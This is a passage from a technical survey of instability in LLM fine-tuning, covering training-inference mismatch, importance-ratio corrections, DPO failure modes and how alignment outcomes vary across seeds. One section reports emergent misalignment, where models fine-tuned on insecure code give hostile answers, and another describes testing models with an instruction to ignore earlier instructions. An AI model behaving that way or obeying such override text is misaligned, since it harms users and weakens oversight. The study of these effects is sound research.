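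Random noise and bias also need different remedies. A larger batch slowly averages out the noise but does not change the bias. Clipping the gradient norm does not help with the bias either when the biased gradients are of ordinary size.

### Rare disagreements over single tokens

Other work gives rare tokens a larger role. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two programs on about 12 million tokens from each of two models. They measured the difference in log-odds, where the odds of a token with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$:

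$$\varepsilon_t=\log\frac{p_t\,(1-q_t)}{q_t\,(1-p_t)}$$

Here $p_t$ is the training program's probability for the sampled token, and $q_t$ is the generation program's.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile of $\lvert\varepsilon_t\rvert$ | 0.336 | 1.055 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.693 | 2.044 |
| Share above 2 | 0 | 0.106% |
| Largest value | 2.13 | 19.38 |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, but in the mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token. The two programs used the same subnetworks in all 24 layers at only 8% of the positions checked. Their logits differed more where they used different subnetworks, but even where the subnetworks matched, the logits differed more than in the dense model.

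Yu and colleagues call the mixture-of-experts distribution heavy-tailed without fitting a tail index. A power law fitted to the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of $e^{|\varepsilon_t|}$, the factor by which the odds differ, has an index of roughly 2.3 for the mixture-of-experts model and 6.5 for the dense one. Two percentiles can't establish a power law, and rounding makes $\varepsilon_t$ unreliable when a probability is very close to 1. Still, the mixture-of-experts model clearly has far more extreme disagreements.

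These disagreements affect training through the mismatch ratio, which a developer can use to correct the weight of each token:

$$k_t=\frac{p_t}{q_t}=p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

The factor $1-p_t$ makes the ratio less extreme for tokens that the training program considers likely. Even so, in a mixture-of-experts model trained with reinforcement learning, the average of $k_t^2$ was about 23, compared with 1 if every token had equal weight. Almost all the variance came from ratios above 1.

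*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a text, image and audio model, attributes collapse to one or a few mismatched tokens in a response. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generation program but only 0.01 in the training program, while the average difference for the other tokens was around 0.001. Batches with more of these responses tended to have larger gradient norms and a larger overall mismatch, and the reward eventually fell. This is a correlation, so a model that was already failing could have produced both the mismatched tokens and the large gradients.

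The importance ratio in the example is also small. Dividing 0.01 by 0.4 gives 0.025, so an exact correction would shrink the token's gradient to a fortieth of its size. Even without a correction, the gradient at the logits is at most about 1.4 times the advantage. *LongCat-Next* suggests instead that the damage comes from a token that the training program would rarely have chosen and that makes the text after it unreliable.

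### Improbable tokens and their systematic error

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, study improbable tokens, which they call the tail of the vocabulary. This is a different tail from that of the gradient noise. If each logit differs between the programs by at most $e_{\max}$, they show that for small errors

$$|\delta_t|\le 2\,e_{\max}(1-p_t)$$

The maximum mismatch for a token with probability 0.99 is therefore only a hundredth of the maximum for a very improbable token. But both are bounded, and with $e_{\max}=0.1$, no importance ratio could exceed about 1.22. The assumption rules out the extreme ratios that Yu and colleagues measured, where some logits differed by as much as 10.

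The theory explains how rounding errors that average to zero can become a bias. If two tokens each have probability 0.001 in the training program, and rounding changes these to 0.0012 and 0.0008 in the generation program, the first token will appear 50% more often than the second. The sampled data will therefore contain more overestimated tokens than underestimated ones. Averaged over the sampled tokens, the generation program's probability will be 4% higher than the training program's.

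Li and colleagues tested a remedy on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They excluded every token whose probability was less than about 1/440,000 of the most probable token's, both from generation and from the training loss. Training stayed stable with this change and collapsed early without it. Discarding any response that contained a token with an importance ratio below 0.0001, which all the runs did, was not enough to prevent the collapse.

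This is good evidence that very improbable tokens can matter, because the change affected little else. But the change removed both the tokens' systematic error and any extreme gradients they caused, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the damage.

### Do importance-ratio corrections help?

A developer can multiply each token's gradient by the exact mismatch ratio, but a few huge ratios may then dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling replaces a ratio above a cap with the cap. Masked importance sampling gives such a token zero weight instead. With a cap of 2:

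| Mismatch ratio | Truncated weight | Masked weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 |

Some masking methods also remove ratios below a lower limit.

Reports disagree about whether these corrections prevent collapse. In *LongCat-Next*, truncation and another correction delayed collapse by only a few steps, so the developers instead removed tokens whose two probabilities differed greatly. The VeXact experiments came close to the results of their matched run by truncating token ratios and also rejecting whole responses whose total mismatch was too large. The experimenters could choose this combination because they had the matched run for comparison, which most developers lack.

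Yu and colleagues tested corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. The results below are for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, trained on grade-school math problems with three seeds and scored on five mathematics tests:

| Treatment of the mismatch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 28.9% |
| No correction | 31.0% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 31.4% |
| Ratio masked outside an interval | 34.2% |
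| Cap that tightens for probable tokens | 34.8% |
| Ratio capped at 1.13 | 8.9% |
| Ratio capped at 1 | 8.8% |

The exact ratio allows extreme weights, but it did slightly better on average than no correction, which leaves every weight at 1. Capping the ratio at 1 prevents large mismatch weights, but it ruined the model and was much more harmful than no correction. This is because the cap reduces the weight of tokens whose probability the generation program overestimates but never increases the weight of those whose probability it underestimates. With tight caps, much of this distortion falls on tokens about which the model is unsure.

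So removing large ratios can introduce a bias that does more harm than the ratios did. The better methods in the table show that well-chosen limits on extreme ratios can still help, although the best two differed by only 0.6 percentage points, with three seeds each.

In PPO, the importance ratio between the current policy and the old one weights each token and determines when the clip takes effect. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed these roles one at a time. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game, with two updates per batch. The model trained almost as well without the weighting, but training became unstable without the clip.

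Replacing extreme ratios with 1 had almost no effect on training stability in that setup, which suggests that extreme ratios were not a major problem there. The clip seems to have helped mainly by stopping the policy from moving too far, although one variant of GRPO remained stable for 300 steps without it.

They also ran GRPO with one update per batch, which fixes the importance ratio at 1. The reward rose at first and later collapsed, as the policy drifted far from the reference model. An extreme ratio cannot have caused the collapse, but a mismatch between the two programs could have, because the ratio is 1 even when they disagree. The VeXact runs with REINFORCE also made one update per batch and had no clip, but they stayed stable. Repeating the one-update GRPO experiment with a matched generation program would test whether the missing clip or the mismatch caused the collapse.

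### Smaller updates and longer responses

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, show that the mismatch depends partly on how the model is trained. When they ran reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its accuracy collapsed near step 300 as the mismatch rose. Most of the ratio corrections they tried delayed the collapse but made it worse. Only truncating individual token ratios prevented it.

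Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ also suppressed the mismatch, so the mismatch must depend on more than the software and the number format. The experimenters suspect that large updates take the model to parameter values where its outputs are more sensitive to small errors. This could create a feedback loop in which the mismatch distorts the updates and the distorted updates increase the mismatch.

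The smoothed gradient norm rose during the failing run, which *Beyond Precision* interprets as growing noise. We cannot tell from a smoothed norm whether a few batches were extreme or most batches became noisier. The lower learning rate does not identify the cause either, because it reduces the effects of noise, bias and unstable steps alike.

Long responses make the problem worse. About 100 steps into training, the average response grew from roughly 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The paper proves that the error in the average gradient is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this upper bound ninefold. It proposes treating the jump in length as a warning and, some time later, starting to halve the learning rate at regular intervals. This kept runs of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models stable.

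*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) reports that truncated and masked ratios helped with reasoning in a single response but worked less well when the model also called tools. A baseline designed to reduce gradient variance stabilized training in both settings. This supports the view that noise contributes to collapse, but it isn't evidence that the noise is heavy-tailed, because lower variance helps either way.

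Some tool-use collapses can be explained by a steady shift in the probabilities of a few tokens, without a rare large gradient to start them. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), the model gradually began to misuse the special tokens that mark the start and end of a tool call. Eventually it often opened a call and immediately ended its turn without naming a tool, though it kept much of its underlying ability to use tools. Supervised fine-tuning on tool-use examples before reinforcement learning prevented the problem in one model and let a second learn more before it became unstable.

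### Training on stale responses

Developers often generate new responses while the model is still being updated, to keep their hardware busy. In this asynchronous training, some responses come from a policy that is several updates old. When importance ratios are computed over whole responses, even modest changes in the policy can give a few responses very large weights.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this with the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted responses would give an average as precise as the weighted one:

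$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the ratio for response $i$. If 63 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 63, the effective sample size of the batch is about 3.9.

In one run, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics problems with responses up to ten updates old. The effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the generating and current policies rose sharply and the reward dropped. In a tool-use run with responses up to two updates old, the gradient norm spiked just before the collapse. One would expect this order of events if a few extreme importance weights caused the failure.

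The order alone doesn't prove it, because a rapidly changing policy also lowers the effective sample size. Both runs also capped the weights. In the mathematics run the cap was 8, so if Huang and colleagues calculated the effective sample size from uncapped ratios, as they do in their own method, the result overstates how much a few responses dominated the actual update.

Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and use a baseline chosen to minimize gradient variance. With both changes, training stayed stable even with responses up to 128 updates old. The smaller learning rate could also have helped by reducing bias, but the result still makes high variance a plausible cause of collapse in ordinary large-scale training. They call the weights heavy-tailed but don't estimate a tail index, so the variance may be finite.

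Tian, Xie and Wei (*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, 2026) tested whether the most extreme tokens themselves cause collapse. They updated a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model 1,024 times on each set of responses. The usual PPO clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 kept the run stable but discarded so many tokens that accuracy stopped improving early. With a much looser range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly until it collapsed.

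Before the collapse, some tokens with negative advantages had ratios below 0.0001. The policy had made them at least 10,000 times less likely than when it sampled them. Tian and colleagues call these trigger tokens, and compared what happened when they removed different parts of the affected responses from the loss:

| Tokens removed from the loss | Outcome |
|---|---|
| none | collapse |
| trigger tokens only | collapse |
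| other tokens after the first trigger | stable |
| everything after the first trigger | stable |
| the whole response | stable |

The trigger tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient because their ratios are tiny. Later tokens have more ordinary ratios, so they still affect the gradient, even though the current policy would almost never write the text that precedes them. GRPO's token ratios do not correct for how unlikely that text is.

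In this experiment, a response becomes unsafe to train on after an extreme ratio appears. This fits the explanation in *LongCat-Next*, where a token to which the training program assigns a very low probability spoils the text after it. Both cases involve rare events, but the damage comes from many updates of more ordinary size, so a rule that removes only the outlying token would not prevent most of it.

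### How DPO lowers the probability of good responses

DPO on a fixed dataset has no importance ratios and no training-inference mismatch. In its best-known failure, the loss falls while the model becomes less likely to produce the preferred responses. *GAW-PO* cites Pal and colleagues (2024), Pang and colleagues (2024) and Razin and colleagues (2025) for this effect, which is strongest when the preferred and rejected responses differ in only a few tokens.

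Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small plain gradient step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

The preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 3, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Their inner product is then 2.4, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes by $1-2.4=-1.4$ units and that of the rejected response by $2.4-9=-6.6$. The gap grows by 5.2 and the loss falls, although both responses are now less likely.

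No gradient here is extreme. The rejected response's gradient only has to be larger than the preferred response's and point in a similar direction, which can easily happen. Improbable tokens can have larger gradients, so the rejected response's gradient can stay large as DPO makes that response less likely, while the gradient of a probable preferred response shrinks.

With a lower $\beta$, DPO can keep taking steps of ordinary size until the policy is much farther from the reference model. DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. This weight falls to 1% of its maximum when $m$ reaches about 46 at $\beta=0.1$, or about 460 at $\beta=0.01$. The lower $\beta$ also makes the maximum weight ten times smaller, but Adam largely cancels that by dividing by the size of recent gradients.

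In October 2026, *GAW-PO* reported a sweep over $\beta$ with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. At low values, standard DPO's scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering fell sharply, while those of the paper's alternative kept improving. The alternative reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected response whose gradients point in a similar direction to those of preferred responses. For example, if a rejected solution contains some correct arithmetic, the method is meant to avoid making that arithmetic less likely.

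This supports the idea that DPO damages useful behavior through conflicting gradients. But the formula gives every rejected token a weight between about 0.27 and 0.73 and every preferred token a weight of 1, so some of the improvement may come from penalizing rejected responses less overall. Giving all rejected tokens the same reduced weight would separate the two effects.

Iterated DPO can add to the drift. In each round, the current policy generates new responses, a person or model compares them, and DPO training starts again. If the developer makes the current policy the new reference, the margin returns to zero and every pair regains a weight of $\beta/2$. The loss then measures drift only since that reset. If the policy's responses have become more alike, it would also produce more closely matched pairs, for which the probability of the preferred response tends to fall.

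This kind of failure may not show up in the gradient norm. A developer can detect it by logging the average log-probability of preferred responses separately from the loss and comparing it in every round with the original reference model's value.

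## How much alignment outcomes differ between seeds

Two runs of the same recipe can both finish without visible failure and still produce models that behave differently. The third claim of the heavy-tail explanation is that extreme gradients cause much of this difference. Researchers have often measured the spread between runs, finding anything from a fraction of a percentage point to tens of points, but they have rarely measured how much of it comes from extreme gradients.

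### Training, answer sampling and test prompts

Suppose a developer trains five models with different seeds, gives each the same set of harmful requests, and finds that they comply at different rates. Some of the difference may come from training and some from random sampling when the models write their answers. A different set of requests might also have changed all five results. For a score averaged over $N$ prompts with $R$ answers to each, the variance is roughly

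$$\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{NR}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation across training seeds, $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ is the spread among one model's answers to one prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread among prompts. Collecting more answers or prompts leaves the first term unchanged, so only more training runs can average it out. When every model answers the same prompts, the third term shifts all the scores similarly and mostly cancels when the models are compared.

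An experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how the first two terms mix. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, not preference fine-tuning, to train Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They ran five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, with five passes over the data. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled as its harmfulness score. In the most extreme case, a Llama model's score after four passes ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

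The models in that case wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the choice of each token partly random. With 440 answers and an average score of 0.78, answer sampling has a standard deviation of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22}{440}}\approx0.020$$

Five scores with that much noise typically span about 4.6 points. Noise alone would produce a span of 9 points in about one of every hundred sets of five, but this case was the most extreme of 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes. Training seeds probably contributed, though their effect is smaller than 9 points. Scores also varied across seeds at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. Apart from any rounding effects, that variation must come from training.

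Fraser and colleagues also tested fixed models five times each at temperature 0.7. Scores varied between runs, and they varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. The main conclusion was more reliable than the individual scores, because fine-tuning substantially raised average harmfulness in every combination.

The wording of the test can matter more than the seed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied the share of training examples that gave the first group's majority answer and measured the result with an agreement score:

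$$\text{agreement}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means that the model favors neither group.

The models learned to answer by giving an option's number. When the test labeled the options with letters instead, the range of agreement scores across training mixtures shrank by 0.04 to 0.19 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and by 0.31 to 0.60 after further training with DPO or GRPO. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the effect of the training mixture, so a model that had seemed to lean toward one party then seemed to lean toward the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models partly learned to prefer certain option labels. Training more seeds and testing them all with the original wording would not have revealed this preference.

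The choice of checkpoint adds a little more variation, since scores fluctuate between saved models within a run. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of uncertainty in language-model evaluation, averages each run's last few checkpoints before comparing seeds, which gives a cleaner estimate of the seed's effect. A developer releasing a single checkpoint should still count the fluctuation, because it affects the model users get.

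### Political values after SFT, DPO and GRPO

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on party opinions with three seeds, rerunning every training stage for each. Each seed changed the data order, the starting values of the LoRA adapter and the responses sampled during GRPO. At test time they took each model's most probable answer to a fixed set of questions, so neither answer sampling nor the choice of questions added to the spread. The table shows the standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds, as a root mean square over eleven training mixtures.

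| Training stages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

Runs that went straight from SFT to DPO had a 30% to 48% smaller spread than runs with SFT alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO generally reduces sensitivity to the seed, but they set aside the path in which DPO follows GRPO. Two of the three models had their largest spread on that path. DPO may be able to narrow the differences between similar starting models but not to undo the larger differences that GRPO introduces.

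Liu and colleagues suggest that response sampling during GRPO may explain its larger spread between seeds in two models. The combined figures probably understate the spread for balanced training data, because they include scores from very one-sided data, which lie close to 0 or 1 and have little room to vary. Still, all three seeds reproduced the main finding that a model's preference for one group was usually more lopsided than its training data.

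### Runs that differ by a point or less

Several recent studies of reinforcement learning measure how capabilities vary between seeds and report small differences. *PRIOR* (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, starting from two different SFT models. *SD-Search* (2026) compared reinforcement-learning methods for a 3-billion-parameter model that looks up information.

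The table compares these results with the SFT runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which taught a model to reason in Greek. The last column gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation, assuming scores follow a normal distribution.

| Study | Training | Seeds | Standard deviation, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRIOR*, first starting model | GRPO | 3 | 0.19 | 0.10 to 1.2 |
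| *PRIOR*, second starting model | GRPO | 3 | 1.08 | 0.56 to 6.8 |
| *SD-Search*, each of two methods | reinforcement learning | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | SFT | 3 | 4.4 | 2.3 to 27.7 |

With three seeds, the true standard deviation could easily be several times the estimate. One estimate is almost six times the other, but the two *PRIOR* intervals overlap, so the experiment does not show that one starting model gives more stable results.

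Averages over several tests also hide larger differences on single tests. In the less stable *PRIOR* runs, the standard deviation was 1.08 points overall but 3.36 on a test about scientific charts. *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents with three seeds that controlled data order and LoRA initialization. It reports standard deviations below 1.6 points on each of its three tests for the two main versions of its method.

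The Greek runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Sampling error from the choice of test questions was about ±3.4 points, so it is unlikely to explain the low score by itself. The low-scoring model did not answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical lengths of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. The seed can therefore have a large effect on one of a model's behaviors and almost none on another.

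If one run in three goes wrong, as in the Greek experiment, a three-seed study has a fair chance of including a bad run. If one run in ten goes wrong, there is a 73% chance that all three runs are good and the study reports a small spread. The studies with spreads of a point or less are good evidence that typical runs resemble each other on these tasks, but they could easily have missed rare bad runs.

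Even when accuracy varies little between seeds, a conclusion about behavior may not hold. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two different rewards, using three seeds for each, and tested how much a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. The results varied more between seeds than between rewards. For one reward, the measured effect changed sign between seeds, so a single run could have supported the opposite conclusion.

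### Misalignment with one seed but not another

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful or hostile responses to unrelated prompts, although training did not directly teach this behavior. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for it in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. For each of two seeds, they trained one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two on a ten-point alignment scale.

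The table shows how much less aligned the insecure-code copy was, with an asterisk for statistically significant gaps.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant gap with either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment was consistent in only two of the 12 models.

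The three mixed results agree on the direction of the gap, which was positive with both seeds in every case but fell short of significance with one of them. Still, the Llama gap doubled from one seed to the other, which would matter to anyone using a single run to decide whether a dataset is safe.

Two seeds are also too few to reliably estimate how often a model becomes misaligned. If half of all runs produced a misaligned model, a quarter of two-seed studies would show consistent misalignment, half would show mixed results, and a quarter would show no misalignment.

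Some of the difference between seeds may be in when misalignment appears. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint before significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, out of 40 steps. If training had stopped at step 20, only the first model would have looked safe. Comparing whole training curves would show whether the seed affects how misaligned a model ends up or only how quickly it gets there.

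### When the data leave behavior open

Runs with different seeds can produce models that behave differently because the training data do not determine that behavior. Many parameter settings may fit the same examples equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, and it can occur without extreme gradients.

In an early study of reward models, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On data similar to their training data, the models had nearly equal accuracy. At the largest size, they predicted human preferences between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

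Eisenstein and colleagues found that when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new responses, they ranked different responses first more than half the time. (Random choices would differ 94% of the time.) Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. When the researchers used one reward model to train a policy with RLHF, the reward models disagreed even more about that policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

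A policy can pick up the particular errors of the reward model it was trained on, even if another reward model would have scored just as well on the validation data. A developer who varies only the fine-tuning seed misses some of the possible variation in outcomes, because all the runs share one pretrained model.

Individual answers can differ between seeds even when average accuracy on familiar data is almost the same. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes/no reading questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but pairs of models disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. If models disagreed at a similar rate on a safety test, the disagreements could include the few requests that matter most.

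**A two-basin example.** The earlier loss $(x^2-1)^2$, with equally good minima at −1 and +1, can show how ordinary noise produces this kind of spread. Suppose a model at −1 refuses 95% of a certain kind of harmful request and a model at +1 refuses 85%. No such request appears in the training data, so the loss is the same for both. With a learning rate of 0.01 and Gaussian noise $\xi$ with a standard deviation of 1, each step gives

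$$x'=x-0.01\,\big[4x(x^2-1)+\xi\big]\approx1.04\,x-0.01\,\xi\qquad\text{near } x=0$$

The noise typically moves $x$ by 0.01, or 1% of the distance to either minimum. But the slope enlarges any existing offset by 4% at every step, so small early differences grow until the run settles on one side. If a run starts at $x_0$, its chance of ending near +1 is about $\Phi(x_0/0.035)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian:

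| Starting point | Runs that end near +1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

Starting from 0, half the models would refuse 95% of the harmful requests and half would refuse 85%, which gives a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, although every run reaches almost the same training loss. No single draw decides which refusal rate a model ends up with, but about half of the variance that determines it comes from the first nine steps, so the data order at the start would matter most.

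Heavy-tailed noise would not change the result for runs that start at 0, since half of them still end on each side as long as the noise is symmetric. It would matter for runs that start at 0.1. Such a run crosses to the other side in the first step only if the noise draw is above 10.4, which practically never happens with Gaussian noise. If the chance of a draw larger than $t$ in either direction is $t^{-1.5}$, about 1.5% of runs would cross in that step. Clipping the gradient at 1 would prevent this by limiting each step to 0.01. Heavy tails can therefore widen the range of starting points from which the seed matters, but seeds can matter a great deal without them.

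*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a real case that may resemble a start near the dividing line. Llama-2 models were trained on a classification task with 40% of the labels deliberately wrong. Performance did not drop with one seed, dropped 11% with another, and collapsed completely with a third. The paper suggests that this amount of label noise is close to a critical threshold, where initialization and data order can determine whether a run succeeds or fails. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show whether ordinary noise or a few extreme gradients made the difference.

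Other experiments suggest that the data and the pretrained model often leave the seed with less influence than in the two-basin example. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three seeds for each combination. The biases varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did. However, models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and the seed had only a small effect.

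In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They were looking for a run that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned on other topics. They found no meaningful example, and the apparent differences shrank as they collected more test answers. They did not vary the seed, so better-aligned solutions may still exist. They also point out that the runs may have reached different minima that all produce misalignment.

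Two models with the same score can differ in stability. In the experiments on political values, some Llama models were neutral from the first training stage onward, while others started with a strong preference and became neutral after one more stage. Liu and colleagues then added an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. This instruction flipped 58% of the relevant answers in the models that had always been neutral, but only 5% to 7% in those that became neutral later. Each group contained only two to four models, and the difference came from training history, not from seeds. Still, the result is a reason to test models trained with different seeds on such instructions as well as on the usual questions.

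### Do heavier tails widen the spread?

To confirm the third claim, researchers would have to measure how heavy-tailed the gradient noise is and how much outcomes vary between seeds in the same runs, or make the tails lighter and see whether the variation shrinks. We found no study that does either for preference fine-tuning.

The closest evidence for the claim is from Chezhegov and colleagues' ALBERT runs, where clipping narrowed the spread mainly on the task with heavier-tailed noise. But they measured a small classifier's loss, which is less informative about how a chat assistant behaves. The TinyLoRA collapses also fit the claim, though they involved an unusual kind of adapter.

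*GRAIN* (2026) describes runs that failed in almost the opposite way. Two Mistral models fine-tuned on medical research questions scored from about 10% to nearly 70%, depending on the seed. In the failed runs, gradients from different examples in the same minibatch often pointed in conflicting directions and canceled out. The resulting updates were very small, so the models seem to have gotten stuck.

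Persistent cancellation explains those failures more naturally than a series of extreme gradients. But a single extreme gradient could have pushed a run into a region where cancellation became common. Logging every example's gradient from the first step would show which came first. If cancellation was already worse in the failing runs before any large update, an extreme gradient could not have started the problem.

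A direct experiment on DPO could compare two groups of runs that differ only in the tails of their gradient noise. At each step, the experimenter would compute an accurate large-batch gradient and add artificial noise in the direction of real minibatch noise. The length of the added noise would come from a light-tailed distribution in one group and a heavy-tailed one in the other, with the same variance in both. The experimenter would then compare how widely the finished models differ in behavior within each group. Changing the clipping threshold would not isolate the effect of the tails, because clipping also biases the average gradient and shortens some steps.

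The tails would be responsible if the heavy-tailed group had a wider spread, whereas ordinary noise would be enough to explain the differences between runs if both groups spread equally. Detecting a twofold difference in standard deviation with 80% probability would take about 18 runs per group if the scores are normally distributed. Most of the studies above used two to five seeds.

### How many runs are enough

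The number of seeds needed to compare two recipes depends on the size of the improvement relative to the spread between seeds. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement), each recipe needs about

$$n\approx2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the improvement. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 seeds per recipe, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 98.

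In the two-basin example, the refusal rate also had a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds. If a better recipe moved one fifth of the runs from the minimum with 85% refusals to the one with 95%, the average would rise by 2 points, and a developer would need roughly 98 runs of each recipe to detect the improvement reliably. Comparing the share of runs near each minimum would not be much easier, because the share and the average contain the same information.

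Testing each model more thoroughly helps only a little when most of the variation comes from training. If training contributes a standard deviation of 5 points and answer sampling contributes 2, the total is about 5.4, and detecting a 5-point gain takes 19 seeds. Removing the sampling noise would reduce that to 16.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies the same formula at 90% power to its own results. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have required about 40. But the standard deviation came from a pilot of three runs, which is a poor basis for planning a larger study. Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and over that range the larger effect would require between 3 and about 400 seeds per recipe.

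Average scores are also the wrong measure if the concern is a rare failure, such as one run in twenty that produces a model with unsafe behavior. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that $n$ clean runs still allow at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed |
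|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits are based on the number of training runs the developer made, including any discarded before choosing a model to release. They don't depend on the number of test prompts. Testing five models on 10,000 prompts each can show very precisely how those five behave, but it doesn't change the 45% limit for the recipe.

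## Reproducing and verifying a training run

Reproducing a training run can mean three things. A bitwise replay means repeating one run and getting identical values for every stored number. Replicating the outcomes means training new models with new seeds and finding about the same average behavior and spread. Replicating the conclusion means changing details that should not matter, such as the base model or the wording of the test, and reaching the same finding.

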